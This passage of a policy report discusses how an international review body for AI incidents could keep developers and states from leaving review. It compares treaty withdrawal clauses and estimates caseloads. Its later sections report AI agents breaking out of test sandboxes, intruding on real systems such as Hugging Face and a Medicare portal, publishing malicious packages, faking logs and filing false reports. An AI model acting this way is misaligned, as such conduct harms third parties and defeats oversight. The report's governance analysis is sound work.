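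Enforcement differs for the same reason. Russian state assets are hard to seize, and nobody can force Turkey to release Kavala. A developer has bank accounts, offices and executives within reach of a domestic court, which can fine it or hold it in contempt. The European figures therefore probably understate how often a company would obey an order backed by such a court, but they may overstate how often it would follow an order it had only promised to obey. A state that defies the Court must still answer to 45 other governments several times a year.

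Cases also reach the two systems differently. The European Court has kept receiving cases from Russians since Russia's exit because they file the complaints themselves. A prisoner, for example, knows that he is in prison and has every reason to complain. The victims of an AI incident may not know that anything has happened, as Australia did not until OpenAI emailed it about the Medicare intrusion. If a developer left a review body that relied on developers' own reports, its reports would stop, and the body might never learn of the developer's past incidents, even if it kept jurisdiction over them.

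The Council of Europe has 46 members, so it can lose one and carry on, although cases against Russia still make up almost 44% of those awaiting execution of a judgment. Only about half a dozen American companies develop frontier models. If one of the largest left, the review body would lose much of its subject matter, and the remaining companies would be competing against one that no longer had to accept the body's orders. Threatening to leave would therefore give each developer more leverage than it ever gave most European states.

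The Inter-American and African human-rights courts restricted exits because individuals held rights under the treaties. A private agreement between a developer and a reviewer might give outsiders no such rights, and the two parties could then end it whenever they liked. They could prevent this by writing the agreement so that victims or a government can enforce it.

### What an AI review body could borrow

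Staged acceptance is the most attractive part of the European model. A developer could accept review for three years and only for released models, then extend it to internal prototypes after seeing how the body handled trade secrets. Britain's experience suggests that this approach can persuade a cautious participant to accept more review over time. But 32 years passed between Britain's first acceptance and Protocol 11, and an AI developer may replace its main model several times in a single year. A statute could keep the trial period but set a date on which review becomes compulsory, so that the change would not have to wait until every developer had agreed.

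The founding document should also specify whether the review body can strike out a condition that a developer attaches to its acceptance and keep the acceptance itself, as the European Court did with Turkey. For example, a developer might accept review "except for incidents during testing". It could reasonably object if it learned only after signing that the body could remove that exception.

A notice period of six months or a year would be enough to prevent the simplest kind of evasion, in which a company discovers an incident and immediately withdraws from review. Incidents during the notice period would remain subject to review, as they did for Greece and Russia, and pending investigations would continue. The developer would also have to preserve its logs until those investigations ended, because reviewers would need the evidence to finish their work.

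For incidents discovered late, the European cut-off is clearly better than the African one. Suppose a developer's exit takes effect in January 2028, and in March its staff find that an agent broke into a hospital's network the previous autumn. The body can investigate if the cut-off applies to the date of the incident, but if it applies to the date of the report, the developer avoids review because it found the incident late. The Medicare intrusion was a late discovery of this kind. The duty to report would also have to continue after the exit, since otherwise the developer could keep the discovery to itself.

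Notice periods and continuing jurisdiction do little to stop a developer from leaving because it expects to lose. The courts' record suggests that a developer would be most likely to leave after an urgent order. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is an instruction to pause a training run, which could cost it a great deal of money within days while competitors carried on. A body that relies on consent should therefore be wary of making such orders its main tool. The power to halt a model in an emergency belongs in a statute that the developer cannot opt out of, and a consent-based body could concentrate on investigations and changes that a company has time to make.

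## How could a treaty keep states under review?

A treaty could keep states under review by making each member accountable for the frontier developers on its territory to a body that no single government can block. No such treaty exists. Some proposed AI treaties do not say who would settle disputes, and the most detailed one would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own laboratories. States can leave almost any treaty, so good drafting can only make leaving slow and burdensome. By early December 2026 the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, had agreed on a dialogue and a channel for warnings, but not on any form of review.

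### Why one country's law may not be enough

A treaty could give the victim's government a right to an investigation that the developer's home state had promised in advance. Under such a treaty, Australia could have demanded the agent's logs after the Medicare intrusion instead of settling for an executive's testimony. An American statute would give investigators better access to OpenAI's staff and records than any treaty could, but Congress can repeal a statute, American officials may not care much about a foreign victim, and the statute would barely apply to DeepSeek.

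*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives three reasons researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules. The hardware supply chain is global, so checking compliance takes cooperation. Harm from AI crosses borders. Competing states may also neglect safety. The third reason is probably the strongest, because the United States is more likely to accept strict review of its own companies if China does the same.

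Some researchers think that treaties are infeasible in the near future and prefer voluntary codes and technical standards. They may be right about the timing. But a treaty body would need national laws to support it anyway, so countries can pass those laws first and connect them through a treaty later.

### How a treaty would reach a company

Treaties normally bind states, so each state usually promises to compel its own companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked this way since 1997. Each member makes the ban binding on everyone in its territory, collects declarations from chemical plants, and lets inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague into plants, including privately owned ones. Under an AI treaty on this model, the United States would require OpenAI by law to give the treaty's investigators its logs, and an American agency would turn their findings into orders.

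The United States would need to pass a law making the treaty body's orders binding domestically. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, did not automatically bind American courts, even though the United States had a duty under international law to comply. Without such a law, a developer could ignore the treaty body's orders.

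The other method is for the treaty body to address companies directly. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries created the European Coal and Steel Community. Its High Authority could demand information from coal and steel companies, issue binding decisions to them, and fine them. The companies could appeal to the Community's court, and national authorities had to enforce the fines.

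A home government cannot delay orders that go directly to the developer. But the six founders deliberately gave up some sovereignty to a shared institution, and neither the United States nor China shows any wish to do that, so the chemical-weapons model is more realistic. To limit delay, the treaty could give governments 30 days to pass an order on to the developer and let the treaty body publicly name any government that misses the deadline.

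### Compulsory jurisdiction and reservations

A treaty can make review a condition of membership or offer it as an option. If review is optional, a state may try to withdraw its consent when it faces a case, as the United States did at the International Court of Justice. It had accepted the court's jurisdiction in 1946 and promised six months' notice before ending that acceptance. In April 1984, it declared that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states, effective immediately. Three days later, Nicaragua sued over American support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours.

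The Court held the United States to the six months and took the case. The United States stopped participating in January 1985, ended its acceptance altogether that October, and lost in June 1986. It then vetoed a draft UN Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

The notice period therefore protected the Court's jurisdiction but did not ensure that its judgment was enforced. An AI treaty that relied on the Security Council for enforcement would fail in the same way, because the United States and China could each veto it. Both countries might also decline to accept an optional clause. Of the Council's five permanent members, only Britain still accepts the Court's general jurisdiction.

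Compulsory jurisdiction would cover more incidents at each member's developers, but fewer states would join. One compromise is to make investigation compulsory for every member and leave binding orders to an optional protocol. A cautious government would then have to open its developers' records, but could wait to see how the investigators behaved before accepting their orders.

Reservations, the exceptions a state attaches when it joins, could undo much of this. The American acceptance of 1946 excluded matters of domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States," which let the defendant decide whether the Court could hear the case. The likely AI equivalent is an exception for national security, and some exception is reasonable because developers do military work. But the White House already treats the disclosure of AI incidents as a national-security matter, so an exception that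 each state could interpret for itself might cover every serious incident. A small panel with security clearances could instead decide whether the exception applied.

A state could also limit review through its own implementing law, even if the treaty banned reservations. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows no reservations to its main articles, yet the American law that implements it lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Negotiators should therefore agree on the essential terms of the implementing laws as well as the treaty.

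### Who may bring a case

If only states can bring cases, the treaty will miss incidents that happen within one country. Australia could have brought a case over the Medicare intrusion. But OpenAI and Hugging Face have their headquarters in the United States, so the American government would have had to bring a case against itself, or another government would have had to care enough to bring one.

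Governments also hesitate to accuse an ally over harm to a private company. Victims should therefore be able to file complaints, and the body should be able to open an investigation on its own initiative. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court can open investigations this way if judges approve. Requiring the same approval here would reassure states that fear a politically motivated investigator.

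### Notice and unfinished cases

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors asked to see two suspected nuclear-waste sites, and suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

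The other parties never settled whether North Korea had validly left. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the 2006 test, but they did not end the weapons programme. The withdrawal clause let North Korea judge its own reasons for leaving and gave everyone else very little time to respond.

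Proposals for AI treaties differ widely on how much notice a state must give before withdrawing. Finke recommends four months for a treaty that caps the computing power used in training. He reasons that a state outside the treaty might start building a data centre large enough to catch up, and that members need to be able to leave before it is finished. The fastest such project to date took about four months. That is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes six months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes twelve.

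For incident review, twelve months' notice of withdrawal is the better choice. An investigation doesn't hold members back much, so it raises less of Finke's concern that outsiders will catch up while a cap restrains members. The notice period has to be long enough for an incident to be discovered and most of the inquiry to be completed. Services Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened. If the United States had given three months' notice of leaving a treaty on the day of the intrusion, Australia would have had about a week to file a complaint.

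A state might still be able to leave a treaty that had no withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars withdrawal from such a treaty, but a state can argue that the parties intended to allow it or that the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. It can also claim a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks that a non-member's chance to overtake the members might qualify. The disputes over Peru and Rwanda showed that including a clear withdrawal clause is safer than leaving it out.

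The treaty also has to protect cases that are unfinished when a state leaves. A state that leaves the International Criminal Court stays bound for a year after giving notice and must keep cooperating with investigations that began before its exit. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, both after the prosecutor had begun examining killings there. Hungary gave notice in June 2025, two months after hosting Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, despite the Court's warrant for his arrest. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving immediately, although the Court's statute requires a year's notice.

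In March 2025, after the Philippines had left the International Criminal Court, its authorities arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to The Hague over killings that dated from before the exit. They did so because a later government chose to cooperate. If a developer's home state left an AI treaty, it might well refuse to cooperate, and the treaty body could not search a San Francisco office by itself. The treaty should therefore require a departing state to keep its implementing law in force until every open investigation ends, and to make its developers preserve their logs. The state could still break these obligations, but it would have to do so openly.

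### Appointments and money

A state can also disable a tribunal without leaving it. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had seven seats, and any WTO member could block an appointment. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment, complaining, among other things, that the body exceeded its mandate and treated its own earlier rulings as binding. In December 2019 the number of judges fell to one, and an appeal needs three. A government that loses in the first round can now stop the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody will hear.

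An AI treaty could avoid this fairly easily if members elected the judges or commissioners by a two-thirds majority and those in office stayed until their successors arrived. The United States and China would prefer a veto, and they might insist on one guaranteed seat each, but that would be a much smaller concession than a veto over who fills the other seats.

Funding creates a similar weakness if one or two governments provide most of it. The Coal and Steel Community financed itself with a levy on coal and steel production, so no government could cut off its funding by withholding a contribution. An AI treaty could put a small levy on frontier developers' spending on computing power. States would collect the levy and could still withhold it, but each could withhold only its own developers' share.

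### States that stay outside

States can more easily refuse a treaty if refusing has no consequences. MIRI's draft treaty would set a presumption against selling AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-members, while members could keep buying chips under monitoring. Scholefield and colleagues describe another proposal, in which an international organisation would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, and the American chemical industry lobbied for US ratification in 1997 partly for that reason.

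These measures work badly against a state that already makes what it needs. The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which an international authority licenses mining on the deep seabed. In 2025 The Metals Company, which had been working under that authority's exploration contracts, applied to the US government for permission to mine instead. A developer could do something similar if one large AI power stayed out of a treaty. If it already had a large office in the non-member state, it could shift its riskiest tests there without relocating.

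Members could also make review a condition of selling in their markets, which would put some pressure on companies from outside.

### How independent should the body be?

Eric Posner and John Yoo argue in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005) that tribunals work better when they depend on the states that use them. They say two states in a dispute mainly want neutral information about the facts and the law. Arbitrators whom the two states appoint for one case have a reason to serve the states' shared interests, because they want to be hired again. Permanent judges with compulsory jurisdiction are freer to pursue their own ideals or the interests of other states. If they do, governments will be less willing to use the court and to obey it. Posner and Yoo compare how often states used and obeyed various tribunals and find no evidence that independence helps. They treat the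 successful European courts as a special case because those courts belong to a much closer political union.

Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter reply in *Why States Create International Tribunals* (2005) that this comparison leaves out some of the best evidence and measures independence poorly. They argue that governments create independent tribunals to make their own promises believable, and then limit the judges through appointments, budgets and political pressure, an arrangement they call constrained independence.

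States choose which disputes to take to which tribunal, and this creates a difficulty for both sides. Two governments that jointly hire an arbitrator have usually decided that they can accept losing. That decision may explain their compliance better than the arbitrator's dependence on them does.

Posner and Yoo's theory also fits an AI incident less well than a border dispute, because most of the people who need the findings are outside the two governments. After the Medicare intrusion, for example, an Australian official wanted a say over whether OpenAI publicised the breach. If the US and Australia had appointed a panel for that one case, it might have served both governments by settling the matter quietly, but other developers would have learned nothing from it.

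Their warning about participation is harder to dismiss, because neither the United States nor China would be likely to join a fully independent court with power over its laboratories. The best available answer seems to be constrained independence, in which states would choose the commissioners and set the rules but could not stop an investigation or edit its findings.

In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Helfer argues that a right to leave a treaty works like insurance. A government that cannot predict how the treaty will turn out is more likely to join, and to accept demanding terms, if it can leave later. The drawback is that easy exit makes every promise less believable and lets a powerful member extract concessions by threatening to leave. AI policy changes unusually fast, so governments would probably value this insurance highly, and an AI treaty without an exit clause might attract few states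 with frontier developers.

### What the AI proposals say

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would regulate development above a threshold of computing power. Government AI safety institutes would audit the largest models. If they found an unacceptable risk, the home state would have to ensure that development paused. Scholefield and colleagues also want companies to report incidents of harm, and they say the treaty must include the United States and China to be effective.

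Their recommendations have no clause on disputes or withdrawal. This is a serious gap because an institute may get deep access only to models built by developers in its own country. If the American institute declared an American model safe and the Chinese institute disagreed, the recommendations would offer no way to decide which was right.

MIRI's draft is far more detailed, although its aim is to stop the development of superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks). Reviewing accidents is not its purpose. A dispute would run as follows:

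1. A member that suspects a violation notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If that fails, the complaining member can go to an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China.
3. The Council can seek more information or call for an inspection of a suspected site. The state must then grant access within 24 hours.
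4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

The timetable is fast, but an inspection needs consensus in the Council, so either founding state could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The Council is also a political body, and the procedure doesn't send the dispute to a court. The draft follows the chemical-weapons model for companies, with a national agency in each member state to penalise forbidden research. It also suggests placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations.

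MIRI's draft treaty requires a departing state to hand over its large clusters of AI chips or permanently disable them during the twelve months' notice. After that, the state could still face sabotage or military strikes if it pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that harsh consequences did not stop North Korea. These penalties would be far out of proportion for incident review, and few governments would join a treaty on reporting accidents if leaving it meant losing their data centres.

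*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes a Global AI Treaty Organisation (GAITO) that would admit companies alongside governments. Companies that provide APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a model, would sign contracts with GAITO and accept basic ethical standards. A company that broke the rules could lose its access keys, though member states could remain in charge of enforcement. Bayer bases the proposal on ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names and gets its power from private contracts.

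This is the most direct route to a company in any of the proposals. But its leverage comes from commercial access to models, so it would do little about a prototype that a developer tests internally. The proposal also doesn't cover disputes or withdrawal. GAITO could borrow from ICANN, whose contracts with the companies that run domains such as .com provide for arbitration.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that opened for signature in 2024. It applies to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For all other companies, each state chooses between applying the treaty's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" against the risks. The state announces its choice in a declaration, which it can change at any time. Drafters made this compromise to attract countries with different attitudes to regulation, and the United States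 signed. But two members can have very different duties towards developers of the same size.

The convention also exempts national security and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The research exemption does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This condition might cover an agent that broke into a health agency. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They can leave the convention on about three months' notice, almost as quickly as they can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and without having to give a reason.

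| Proposal or treaty | Who acts against a developer | Who settles disputes between states | Terms for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The home state, after a finding by AI safety institutes | Not specified | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft | A national agency in each state | Executive Council, at first the United States and China | 12 months' notice; loss of large chip clusters |
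| Bayer's GAITO | Member states, with suspension of access keys | Not specified | Not specified |
| Council of Europe convention | The home state, by a method it chooses | The states themselves, by negotiation | About three months' notice |

None of the four would create an independent body to investigate an incident and rule on it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In May 2026, after President Trump's visit to Beijing, China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI with the United States (South China Morning Post, 2026). At the September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to hold the next exchange by November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*.

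In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while Beijing wrote "AI" in both places. The difference may be only one of wording, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But neither statement defines an incident, so the two sides could also disagree about what deserves a warning.

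Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the United States, said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. He described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

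Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement. The agreement concerns weapons and would not apply to an incident at a developer.

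The channel could still be useful. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a prompt warning might stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the published terms give neither side a right to see logs, question engineers or get an answer, and either side could stop responding without formally withdrawing.

The two countries are also still in dispute over chips. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was restricting chips while it was building the channel. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist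 regulation" of the technology. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but a treaty with binding review looks very distant.

### If only one of them joined

If the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and Australia joined a review treaty and China stayed out, the treaty would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Europe's Mistral, as well as most of the world's AI computing power. It would not cover DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI. If somebody in Germany ran a DeepSeek model that attacked a hospital, the German operator would have to answer for it, but DeepSeek would not.

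Suppose the treaty body orders OpenAI to suspend a training run for eight weeks. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, or 30 weeks, so the delay would use up more than a quarter of it, but only if every American developer stopped. If Anthropic and Google carried on, the lead might hardly shrink, and most of the loss would fall on OpenAI. OpenAI would then have a strong reason to lobby for withdrawal from the treaty, but the US government would have much less reason to withdraw.

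An order that stopped all American developers would put the US government under intense pressure to leave the treaty, because it would lose eight weeks to a rival that the treaty did not bind. Investigations would create far less pressure to leave, since they would only take up some engineers' time and reduce secrecy. Secrecy might even be easier to protect if China stayed outside the treaty, because no Chinese official would sit on the body that read the logs.

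In the opposite case, China joins with other countries and the United States stays out. The treaty would cover DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, but it would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare intrusion or the false visa applications, which all involved American developers. China would have its own reason to leave, because a halt would put its companies further behind. Washington might also put pressure on the body from outside, as it did in 2025 when it sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court.

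A treaty could avoid these problems by taking effect only after both the United States and China had ratified it, but that could delay it for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which requires ratification by 44 named states, including both countries, opened for signature in 1996 and still has not taken effect. A better rule would let investigations begin once a few states had joined and would postpone any power to halt all of a country's developers until both the United States and China were members.

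## How many cases would a review body receive?

A review body would probably receive about a dozen cases a year if developers had to report every break-in and escape by their AI agents, and if the body investigated related incidents together. If developers also had to report near misses, it could receive more than 200 reports. With a trigger as narrow as California's, it might receive one case a year or none. These figures are rough because no government appears to have published a count, and nearly everything the public knows about incidents in 2026 comes from disclosures that developers made in the second half of that year.

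### The incidents of 2026

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access. But Anthropic and the contractor Irregular had misunderstood each other, and Irregular's test environment was open to the internet.

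Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it identified the company as real. In September Anthropic added a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

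OpenAI (2026) reported two similar cases on August 4. In one of Irregular's tests, an OpenAI model broke into a real website that happened to share a fictional target's name. The other arose at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had given agents internet access to download tools. AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another developer's models. Anthropic has acknowledged an incident in AISI's testing of Mythos 5.

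Models from Google and Meta also reached real companies during Irregular's tests. Much less is public about those cases, though Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* includes Google and Meta in the year's series of agent incidents.

Milder incidents became public in the autumn. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Census Bureau sites in unexpected ways, without reaching any non-public SEC information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted real forms, ran commands on an outside server and got around access restrictions. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that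 the server belonged to a university. Claude Mythos Preview had hit an error in the university's public analysis tool and exploited a flaw to finish its calculation.

Each row of the table below is one episode, which may contain many separate events. The table includes containment failures, in which agents got outside the environment meant to confine them, and excludes behaviour seen only in simulation. The last three columns show whether each episode meets California's definition of a "critical safety incident", the FRONTIER Act's definition of the same term (as if the bill were already law), and the EU's definition of a "serious incident". "Unclear" means the answer depends on an undefined legal term or an unpublished fact.

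| When | Developer | What happened | Made public | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | An early Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | September 9 | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Between April and July | Anthropic | Opus 4.7 attacked a real company | July 30 | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Between April and July | Anthropic | Mythos 5 published a malicious package | July 30 | No | Unclear | Unclear |
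| Between April and July | Anthropic | A research model broke into a company's application | July 30 | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| May and June | OpenAI | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | August 26 | No | Unclear | No |
| May, and August of a disputed year | Anthropic | A model submitted 20 visa applications | October 9 | No | Unclear | No |
| June 18 | OpenAI | An agent entered Australia's Medicare portal | September | No | Unclear | No |
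| July 11–13 | OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face | July 21 | Unclear; officials said no | Yes | Unclear; OpenAI filed a report |
| July 18 | Anthropic | A model sent police a false tip | October 9 | No | No | No |
| July 25–28 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Agents went beyond the limits of AISI's test | August 4 | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| By July 29 | OpenAI | A model broke into a real website in Irregular's test | August 4 | No | Unclear | Unclear |
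| Summer | OpenAI | Agents misused US government websites | September 25 | No | Unclear | No |
| Around the end of September | OpenAI | An agent hacked a system in New South Wales | By October | No | Unclear | No |
| Unclear | Anthropic | A model ran commands on a university's server | October 9 | No | Unclear | No |
| Unclear | Google | A model reached a real company in Irregular's tests | By late September | No | Unclear | Unclear |
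| Unclear | Meta | A model reached a real company in Irregular's tests | By late September | No | Unclear | Unclear |

### How the trigger changes the total

| Trigger | Clearly met | Unclear | Possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| FRONTIER Act | 1 | 14 | 1 to 15 |
| EU AI Act | 0 | 9 | 0 to 9 |

The total varies least under SB 53 because nobody has reported a death or an injury. The only incident that might qualify is the Hugging Face attack, because of the faked logs. State officials ruled it out, but a court might disagree.

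The number of cases under the FRONTIER Act depends almost entirely on the meaning of "loss of control", which the Act does not define. On a narrow reading, a developer has lost control when it can no longer direct or stop its agents. The Hugging Face attack fits this reading because it went on for three days without OpenAI knowing. On a wide reading, a developer has lost control of any agent that gets past its limits, and 15 of the 16 episodes could count. The exception is the false police tip because, as Search Engine Journal notes, the model's instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

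Anthropic's reassessment of its own incidents shows how unstable this test could be. In July Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, partly because the models had reasoned that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgment after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript. When researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A developer applying the FRONTIER Act might have decided in July that it had nothing to report and six weeks later that it did.

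Under the EU rules, the nine unclear cases are those in which agents may have taken credentials or private data and the victim may have been in Europe. The Commission would also have to decide whether the harm was serious and whether the rules cover unreleased models. The RubyGems incident, on which OpenAI filed no formal report, would be a tenth unclear case.

### Adding near misses

A near-miss rule would raise the total more than any choice among these three triggers. Hoefer explains that the voluntary federal practices of October define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison showing that neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires developers to report such events. Neither law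 has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

Several other publicly reported incidents are candidates for the list. Hindustan Times, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI's investigation uncovered at least six other attempted breaches. The research group Transluce separately found that an agent had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. If these incidents do not overlap, adding them would bring the list from 16 to at least 23.

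The true number is probably much higher. If California is right that there were more than 80 incidents at OpenAI, a single developer might take up all of a review body's time. Testing persistent models may also routinely produce near misses. OpenAI says that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they run in, while a newer model built for long tasks often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside it.

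Some apparent near misses are not worth reporting. OpenAI told Huamani and Burke that notifying an organisation does not mean there was a security incident. Its agents often visit government websites just to look something up. A rule requiring a report of every unexpected visit would make the few important ones hard to find.

### One incident or nineteen?

AISI's test could count as one case because it was one evaluation, or as two because two developers' models took part. It could also count as 19, the number of unsanctioned events, or as ten, the number of runs across which Schwab and colleagues report those events. The visa applications could be one case or 20, and the Hugging Face attack could be one case or about 700 if each agent involved were counted separately.

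Counting by episode makes the most sense for a review body, because the main questions (who set up the test, who was watching, and why nobody stopped it) have the same answers for every event in an episode. But a developer would then have an incentive to describe separate failures as one episode, so the body should also receive the number of events and decide for itself how to group them.

Episodes at different companies can also share a cause. Seven of the 16 rows, spread across four developers, involve Irregular's test environment. In one of them, OpenAI's model attacked a real website because its address matched a fictional name, and Opus 4.7 attacked a real company for the same reason. One investigation of Irregular could cover all seven if the review body had power over contractors as well as developers. The message board that OpenAI's agents began in training also led to the Hugging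 Face attack, so those two rows count as one case. Grouped by cause, the 16 episodes become nine cases.

### Late discoveries

None of the 16 episodes was public on June 30, although at least five had begun by then. A review body checking its caseload that day would have concluded that it had no cases.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not recognize the significance of the May warning signs until an audit in July. Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest April break-in. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar pointed out that the company began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would have detected the incidents.

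The January break-in took even longer to find. Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents to read the transcripts, missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside reviewer, so preparing for the review added a case to the count.

Most of the visa applications may date from 2025 rather than 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while Hoefer gives the months without a year. If the official is right, most were filed more than a year before the public heard of them. The 2026 total will probably keep rising through 2027 because of similar delays.

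A rising count can also reflect better detection. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four break-ins and no others of similar severity. That is fairly reassuring, although Anthropic used its own model to check its own models. A later search for milder cases found the ones involving the forms and the university server.

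OpenAI or Anthropic appears in 14 of the 16 rows, and Google and Meta have one each. This may mean that Google and Meta have safer tests, run fewer of them, or have looked less hard for incidents. An AI expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. A review body should avoid treating the companies that report the most incidents as the most dangerous, because that would give those companies a reason to stop looking.

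### Official counts and public databases

California does not appear to have published how many reports it has received under SB 53. Its annual summaries begin in 2027, and the first could easily show no critical safety incidents. The European Commission has not published a total either, although OpenAI has filed a report on the Hugging Face attack.

The White House has been just as vague. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes a statement in which the Super Intelligence Force said Anthropic had disclosed "various prior incidents", without giving a number. The closest figure to an official count is California's allegation of more than 80 incidents at OpenAI, which is one party's claim in a lawsuit.

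Public databases give much larger numbers because they count different things. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Schwab and colleagues. Its editors and contributors collect reports, mostly from the press, of harm or near-harm involving any kind of AI. A self-driving car crash or a voice-cloning scam can count, even if the company that trained the model had nothing to do with it.

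The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find events in news coverage. It also includes hazards, which could have led to harm but did not. Schwab and colleagues say it shows an even sharper increase since January 2025.

Adding the two totals together could count the same event twice, and dividing either by the number of frontier developers would be misleading. Both totals also depend heavily on publicity. A model's failed attempt to escape a company's test environment would appear in neither unless somebody disclosed it, and such attempts would be a large part of a review body's work.

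### Three yearly estimates

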